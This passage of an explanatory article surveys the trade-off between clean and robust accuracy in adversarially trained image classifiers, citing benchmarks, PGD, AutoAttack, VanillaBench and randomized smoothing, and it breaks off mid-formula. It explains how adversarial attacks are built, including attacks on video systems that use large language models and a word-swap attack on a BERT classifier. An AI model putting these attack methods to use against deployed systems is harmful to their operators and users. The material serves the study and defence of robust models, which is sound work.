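# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in adversarially robust learning, and whether added knowledge avoids it

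## What are clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the trade-off between them?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier can label more than 90% of pictures correctly and still mislabel nearly all of them once an attacker slightly alters the pixels. Developers can train a classifier to withstand such changes, but it then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than an ordinary one does. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and they disagree about what causes it and whether it is unavoidable. One proposed way to avoid it is to give the model knowledge that people already have, such as the fact that stop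 signs are octagonal.

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a model fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the colour values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. On the scale used by GoogLeNet, the image network they attacked, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

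Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change matters by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. An image has thousands of values, so the sum can change a lot even though no single value moves by more than ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

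### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness is vague unless it comes with a description of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this description the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to make the model give any wrong label or a particular one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret.

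The capability is usually a limit on the size of the change. Write an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the change (the perturbation) as a list δ of the same length. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the threat model allows. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

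*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public ranking of robust models, uses limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 values. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range if the rest stay the same, or all of them to change by a little over 2/255.

These budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues use thresholds small enough that the true label should not change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because they alter the images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend using them, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail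 under more realistic threats too.

### The two accuracies

Let f be a classifier and let (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) be test images with their correct labels. The bracket **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\mathrm{Clean}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

$$\mathrm{Robust}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

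Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation δ within the allowed budget.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, is within any budget. If the classifier gets the unchanged image wrong, the minimum for that image is 0, so each term of the second sum is at most equal to the matching term of the first. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

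Published robust accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy because many papers use the term more loosely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that stay correct under one fixed attack, which may try few of the allowed perturbations and may leave out δ = 0. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose accuracy under a one-step attack rises above their clean accuracy, while a many-step attack brings it down to nearly 0%. These networks have learned to handle little beyond the exact displacement used in training, so their robust accuracy in the strict sense is close to zero.

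### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, 𝒟 for the distribution that images and labels come from, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

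Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

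$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The projection Π moves the result back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. For example, a colour value might be 100 in the original image and 107 after the random start. If the gradient shows that raising this value would raise the network's loss on the current image, the step adds 2, which gives 109. That is 9 away from the original, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient pointed the other way, the value would go to 105 and the projection would leave it there. Each step does the same for all the other values at once. After seven steps, the training procedure updates the network's weights using the altered image and its original label, as it would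 for any other example.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for their networks, and rely on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

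### Bounds from above and from below

An attack such as PGD searches for a perturbation that fools the classifier. If it finds one, the image doesn't count towards robust accuracy, but it can also miss one that exists. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search lowers that bound. For example, a single CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

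A certified defence tries to prove, for a given image, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and has a proof for. Because an image without a proof may still be safe, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and certified accuracy is often far below it. Occasionally the two bounds are close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its measured robust accuracy to 93.96%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points.

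Those attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built because PGD on its own often makes a defence look more robust than it is. One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, which has to be tuned for each model. Another is the usual cross-entropy loss. If the network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing its predictions.

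AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the full set.

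AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is less reliable for some models than others. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks can fail on these for reasons unrelated to robustness. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, which is designed against the complete defence.

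### Three claims under one name

The word "trade-off" covers three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that existing models trained for robustness have lower clean accuracy than comparable vanilla models, which are trained normally with no defence. This observed gap can be measured directly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found only two published robust models with higher clean accuracy than a vanilla model of matching design, both by less than half a percentage point. The gap doesn't always appear, though. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with FGSM cut one network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

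A much stronger claim is that, for a given distribution of images and a given perturbation budget, no classifier that could exist achieves both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy. If this impossibility claim is true of some task, more data and larger networks will not remove the trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that such a conflict can exist under certain distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues with tracing it to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Showing that the conflict can exist does not establish that real photographs follow such a distribution.

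Alternatively, a classifier with both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy may exist, but current data, models and training methods may be unable to find it. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this possibility in 2014, noting that a large enough network can represent practically any function but that training is not guaranteed to find the right one. Mądry and colleagues observed such a failure when they trained their smallest networks against PGD. The networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers.

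An observed gap is compatible with either explanation, because the failure of existing models to reach both optima doesn't prove that no classifier can. One classifier that reached both would refute the impossibility claim for its task and budget.

### The frontier

It helps to picture a chart with clean accuracy along the bottom and robust accuracy up the side. Put three invented models on it:

| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
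|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 5% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 40% |

B has higher clean and robust accuracy than C, so there is no reason to choose C. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, since B's clean accuracy is 8 points lower than A's but its robust accuracy is 45 points higher. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures, here A and B. If C's developers improve it until it matches B, they may report that they have overcome the trade-off because both accuracies rose, but the frontier hasn't moved. A model with 93% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy would move it. The 38-point gap between B's own clean and robust accuracy is separate from the trade-off, and some gap can remain even in a model that gave up no clean accuracy.

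Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, provide a real frontier. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five different budgets and tested every version with 20-step PGD, so the right-hand column holds upper bounds:

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (vanilla) | 95.09% | 0.00% |
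| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |

Further down the table, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The first step lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 20.5, while the last lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.5. But the table shows the trade-off for a single network design. A wider network that Hou and Liu trained at 8/255 reached 86.40% clean accuracy and 45.09% under attack, both higher than in the bottom row.

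Their own method, the Threat Conditional Network, takes the budget as an extra input. On the 18-layer design, it scores 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy. Together these scores would be far beyond the frontier, but they appear to come from different budget settings. To get both at once, a user would have to know in advance which images an attacker had altered.

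## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Measuring how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy requires comparing a robust model with the same model after ordinary training. Papers on robust models usually report only the robust model's clean accuracy. For VanillaBench, Bunzel collected the accuracies of ordinarily trained ("vanilla") models to compare with all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking. In the strictest comparison, which uses only vanilla networks of exactly the same design, the robust models' clean accuracy is on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and threat model.

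### The choice of vanilla model

RobustBench ranks these models in four tracks. Two use CIFAR-10, one with each of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets given earlier. The third uses CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The fourth uses ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models in each track and various vanilla models.

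| Track | Robust models | Best vanilla model | Median vanilla model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

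The best and median vanilla accuracies come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The best on ImageNet is 91.0%, which the CoCa model reached in 2022. Many robust models use weaker network designs than CoCa, so adversarial training does not account for all of the 17.88-point gap. The full gap still matters to a company that would otherwise install the best vanilla model. Comparing models of the same design isolates the effect of adversarial training and halves the ImageNet gap.

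The median is a less reliable reference because it depends on which results the leaderboard includes. The ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that were given only one or a few examples of each class. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries each. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best vanilla model published in the same year, which changed the averages by less than 0.2 points. Vanilla accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% in 2019, leaving little room to improve.

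Matching by design can also mislead, because 94 of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match are compared with a proxy, a related network used when nobody had published the exact design's accuracy after ordinary training. WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for robust models, has 70 layers and a width factor of 16. Its proxy, WideResNet-40-8, is half as wide and a little over half as deep, and scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. If the larger network would score higher after ordinary training, the comparison underestimates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

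The proxies seem to overstate the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, probably because of an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and trails its proxy by 20.21 points. The proxy's accuracy is therefore 95.34%, exactly that of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives a CIFAR-100 accuracy of 80.75% for a comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, which the robust model would trail by only 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.47 points is therefore unreliable. The figure from exact matches, 13.96 points, is more reliable, though it comes from ten models.

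Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, one on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track and one on ImageNet. But the paper also reports that the most robust ℓ2 model scored 0.17 points above its baseline, so there are at least three. Both ℓ2 comparisons use proxy baselines. With exact matches, every robust model on the CIFAR tracks lost clean accuracy, by at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet comparison uses an exact match, but Bunzel chose older baselines there, trained with an original recipe rather than a later, improved one. A robust model trained with recent methods could beat such a baseline even if adversarial training had lowered its clean accuracy.

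The main weakness of VanillaBench is that Bunzel took the vanilla accuracies from publications and code libraries instead of training the networks under one protocol. The robust and vanilla versions of a network can therefore differ in more than adversarial training. For example, about a quarter of the robust models on the CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks had additional training data, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

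The averages also mix old and new models. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the mean clean accuracy of robust models was 87.14% for those published in 2018, 84.56% for 2020 and 93.16% for 2023. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 62.56% for 2019 to 77.35% for 2024, the latest year in the data. The ten most robust ImageNet models trail the median vanilla model by about 4.6 points of clean accuracy, roughly half the average gap for the whole track.

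### The cost at different budgets

Hou and Liu provide the controlled comparison that VanillaBench lacks. They trained each network both normally and adversarially, with the same learning rates and number of passes through the data. The first section gave their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They repeated the experiment with WideResNet-28-10 and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each network lost at each training budget.

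| Dataset | Network | Vanilla accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.09% | 2.00 | 3.98 | 6.58 | 11.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37% | 0.70 | 2.15 | 4.46 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.42% | 5.59 | 9.31 | 14.34 | 19.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38% | 3.84 | 6.95 | 11.20 | 18.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.40% | 0.17 | 2.23 | 4.96 | 8.90 |
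| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84% | 0.76 | 2.34 | 5.41 | 10.02 |

The drop in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget in every row. It is 1.4 to 2 times as large at 8/255 as at 4/255. This is one reason not to compare Bunzel's ImageNet average, at 4/255, directly with the CIFAR averages, at 8/255.

A model can gain some robustness with very little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarially training WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 0.70 points and raised its accuracy under attacks of that size from 50.41% to 88.55%. Its accuracy under larger attacks, of size 8/255, was still only 14.12%.

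CIFAR-100 has the largest losses in percentage points, but the error rate grows by a larger factor on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, adversarial training more than triples ResNet-18's error rate on CIFAR-10, from 4.9% to 15.9%, and less than doubles it on CIFAR-100, from 24.6% to 44.4%. A user who already had to check a quarter of the outputs may mind the extra mistakes less than one who hardly had to check any.

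Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of the images that a CIFAR-10 classifier receives come from an attacker with a budget of 8/255, and every mistake is equally bad. The robust ResNet-18 loses 11.02 points on ordinary images and gains 43.10 on attacked ones, where the vanilla network gets nothing right. It makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$43.10\,p>11.02\,(1-p),$$

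which holds when p is above about 20%. Few systems face that many attacks, but the assumption of equal harm is also unrealistic. An attacker will usually choose the images where a mistake does the most damage.

Other methods can lose less accuracy than basic adversarial training does. With its budget input fixed at 8/255, the ResNet-18 version of Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network has 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD. Both are higher than with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 7.65 points below the vanilla network's, instead of 11.02. Because the budget input stays fixed, the user doesn't need to know which images an attacker has altered.

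### How the leading models work

The most robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench do much better than these. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a 94-layer WideResNet to 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, using a very large number of generated training images. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified that network without retraining it, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy only slightly, to 93.63%.

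Inside an image network, each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in different parts of the picture. MeanSparse runs the training images through the network once and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. It then inserts a step before each activation function, the nonlinear operation that follows a layer. This step changes a value a to

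$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and α is 0.25. Every value between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.40, and other values stay the same. If an attacker pushes a value from 0.38 to 0.44, it still becomes 0.40, so the change has no effect at that point in the network. The idea is that values near the mean are too common to reveal much about the picture, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them.

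The effect of MeanSparse depends on α. On another robust CIFAR-10 network, an α of 0.25 raised accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks from 73.87% to 74.74%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.03 points. At 0.50, both accuracies were lower than without MeanSparse because it also erased useful information.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. Within the band around the mean, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero, which can stall a gradient-based attack. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient masking can explain the gain against white-box attacks. They also report gains against black-box attacks, and say that an adaptive attack reduces robust accuracy slightly but leaves it well above that of the original network. The gain on the record model was only 1.57 points, though, so even a slight reduction matters. MeanSparse makes a robust model a little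 more robust but leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, and Amini and colleagues found that it doesn't help vanilla models.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) aims at clean accuracy instead. It runs a robust classifier and a more accurate vanilla one on the same picture and mixes their outputs. Suppose the robust model has a weight of 0.6 and the vanilla model 0.4. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust model is wrong with low confidence, giving "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, while the vanilla model gives "cat" 0.95. The weighted average for "cat" is 0.62, so the mixture is right. If an attacker then alters another cat picture so that the vanilla model gives "dog" 0.99, but the robust model still gives "cat" 0.95, the average for "cat" is 0.57 and the mixture is still right.

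Both outcomes depend on the robust model being confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. MixedNUTS therefore transforms the class scores before mixing them, using settings chosen by searching over candidate values. The transformation barely changes the underlying classifier's accuracy, which suggests that the improvement comes from better confidence.

On CIFAR-10, *MixedNUTS* reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.56 points higher than the MeanSparse model's, and its robust accuracy is 5.57 points lower. The mixture is large, at about 500 million parameters. Its vanilla half is a strong model pre-trained on a large dataset, so a fair estimate of the clean accuracy lost would compare the mixture with that model alone. MixedNUTS is 4.3 points below the best vanilla accuracy in VanillaBench, 99.50%.

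### Scaling up, and a comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues had set out to learn whether larger networks and more training images would be enough to solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, one version of it is

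$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

L is the loss on test images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, a, b and E come from the fit. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. A loss of E corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

The formula was useful in the range where it could be tested. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, then reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the old record.

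The 90% limit is far more speculative. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their own best model took on the order of 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by about nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes one family of networks and one training method, and a better method would have a different curve.

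The research team's best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. To see whether people could do better, three team members labelled the altered versions of those images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered versions. If people would get the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula.

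The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original class with enough confidence. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, because the altered image seemed to show that other class clearly. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

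The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. All three labellers worked on the project, and they saw images designed to fool a network. An attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. The rise to 96.46% is partly automatic, because the team used the labellers' answers to decide which images to remove. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR-10 images appear to show. This explains part of the gap between a robust model's clean and robust accuracy, but not why its clean accuracy is lower than a vanilla model's.

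### Robots, video and text

Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy outside image classification, and the loss may be much worse in robotics. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the adversarial robustness-accuracy tradeoff in robot learning*, tested it on autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. Newer training methods improved the balance a little, but the loss in ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. If both are in the same units, adversarial training would be a net benefit only if attackers altered more than about 90% of the inputs, compared with 20% for the CIFAR-10 network above. Lechner and colleagues conclude that robust training needs further advances before it can benefit robots in practice.

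Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained *FrameShield*, a system that detects abnormal events such as fights and road accidents in surveillance video, with and without attacks. It uses a model that relates video to text to score each short stretch of video by how well it matches the words "normal" and "abnormal". They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a successful attack can push the figure far below that by reversing the scores. The attack budget was 0.5/255 in ℓ∞, a sixteenth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

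| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 8.0% | 81.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 89.5% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
| TAD | 93.4% | 85.1% | 7.4% | 77.2% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 80.2% | 9.3% | 78.7% |
| MSAD | 86.3% | 78.9% | 8.6% | 76.2% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points on four of the five datasets. It improved accuracy under attack by many times that amount, so the trade-off is very different from the one in robotics.

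However, the overall score can understate how much adversarial training reduces clean performance. It depends largely on distinguishing entirely normal videos from those with an incident, but an operator also needs to know when the incident happened. Nafez and colleagues trained a version on ShanghaiTech with the correct label for every frame. Adversarial training lowered its overall AUROC from 98.1% to 95.4%, but within the videos that contained an incident, AUROC fell from 83.6% to 71.6%.

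In the same experiment, raising the training budget from 0.5/255 to 1/255 reduced the overall clean score from 95.4% to 68.1%, and the score under an attack of 0.5/255 from 90.1% to 26.1%. Because both scores fell, this looks like a failure of training rather than a trade-off. Another result from Nafez and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they raised the budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255 during training, the ordinary FrameShield system kept a clean score of 88.1% on ShanghaiTech and 86.5% under attack. They correctly note that this doesn't improve on a fixed budget of 0.5/255, but it suggests that raising the budget gradually can prevent the collapse.

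Nafez and colleagues also attacked two video systems that use large language models to describe what is happening. On ShanghaiTech, the attacks reduced one system's AUROC from 95.6% to 16.0% and the other's from 91.0% to 21.4%. Such systems are therefore vulnerable, but the study didn't measure how much clean performance a defence would sacrifice, because neither system was retrained adversarially.

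Hou and Liu measured the loss of clean accuracy for a smaller language model, a BERT-based classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with others of similar meaning, within a budget that limits how different the replacements may be. Ordinary training gave 94.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 94.5% at a budget of 0.3 and 93.1% at 0.9, the largest they tried. That 1.1-point drop is small next to the image results, but the training also improved robustness less. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose only from 7.9% to 23.3%.

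## How much accuracy do certified defences cost?

Certified defences ensure that a stronger attack won't break the model on the images they can certify. How much accuracy they lose varies widely. On CIFAR-10, one certified network from 2026 comes within 3 points of an ordinary network's clean accuracy, but it guarantees its predictions only against small perturbations. On ImageNet, a network of the same type, certified against ℓ2 perturbations up to size 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, less than half that of the best ordinary model. Much of this loss comes from the proof methods rather than from robustness itself.

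*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides certified defences into randomized smoothing, Lipschitz networks and relaxation methods. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2 budgets.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest ℓ2 radius that such a vote can guarantee. The method has four steps:

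1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run an ordinary network, the base classifier, on every copy and take the most common class as the prediction.
3. Use the vote count to calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy this class.
4. If p is above ½, certify that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) changes the prediction.

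Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so the certified radius is 0.58 at σ = 0.25 and 1.16 at σ = 0.5.

The proof considers what a perturbation δ does to the vote. It shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖, and the worst possible base classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the share of votes for the top class falls from p to

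$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.25 lowers the share to 91% at worst, and one of size 0.5 lowers it to 63% at worst. At size 0.58, the worst-case share reaches one half and the guarantee ends. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so in principle it also covers a system that combines networks with logical rules.

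Doubling σ would double the radius if p stayed the same, but p falls. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a total ℓ2 length of about 14, which is 24 times the radius in the example. Noise on that scale hides detail that the base classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy pictures to help it cope, but training can't bring back detail that the noise has erased. Their CIFAR-10 results show the effect:

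| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The standard networks in Hou and Liu's experiments reach about 95% accuracy on the same dataset. A poor choice of σ can lose a lot of clean accuracy for little gain in certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 increases certified accuracy by one point but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

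Some of the zeros in the table result from the limited number of samples, not from the classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so no image can receive a certificate at radius 1.0, however robust the prediction is.

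On ImageNet, where no other certified defence worked at the time, they smoothed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. With the best noise level for each radius, its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 (67% clean), 37% at 1.0 (57% clean) and 12% at 3.0 (44% clean). These radii are larger than the ones for CIFAR-10 partly because ImageNet pictures are larger. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so a picture with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the noise and be certified at twice the radius.

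The formula can also understate how robust a smoothed classifier is. It gives the best guarantee possible from the vote alone, but the real base classifier is rarely the worst one consistent with that vote. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed prediction stays the same however far the input is moved, even though its certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

A simplification in step 3 can shrink the radius further. The full formula is

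$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

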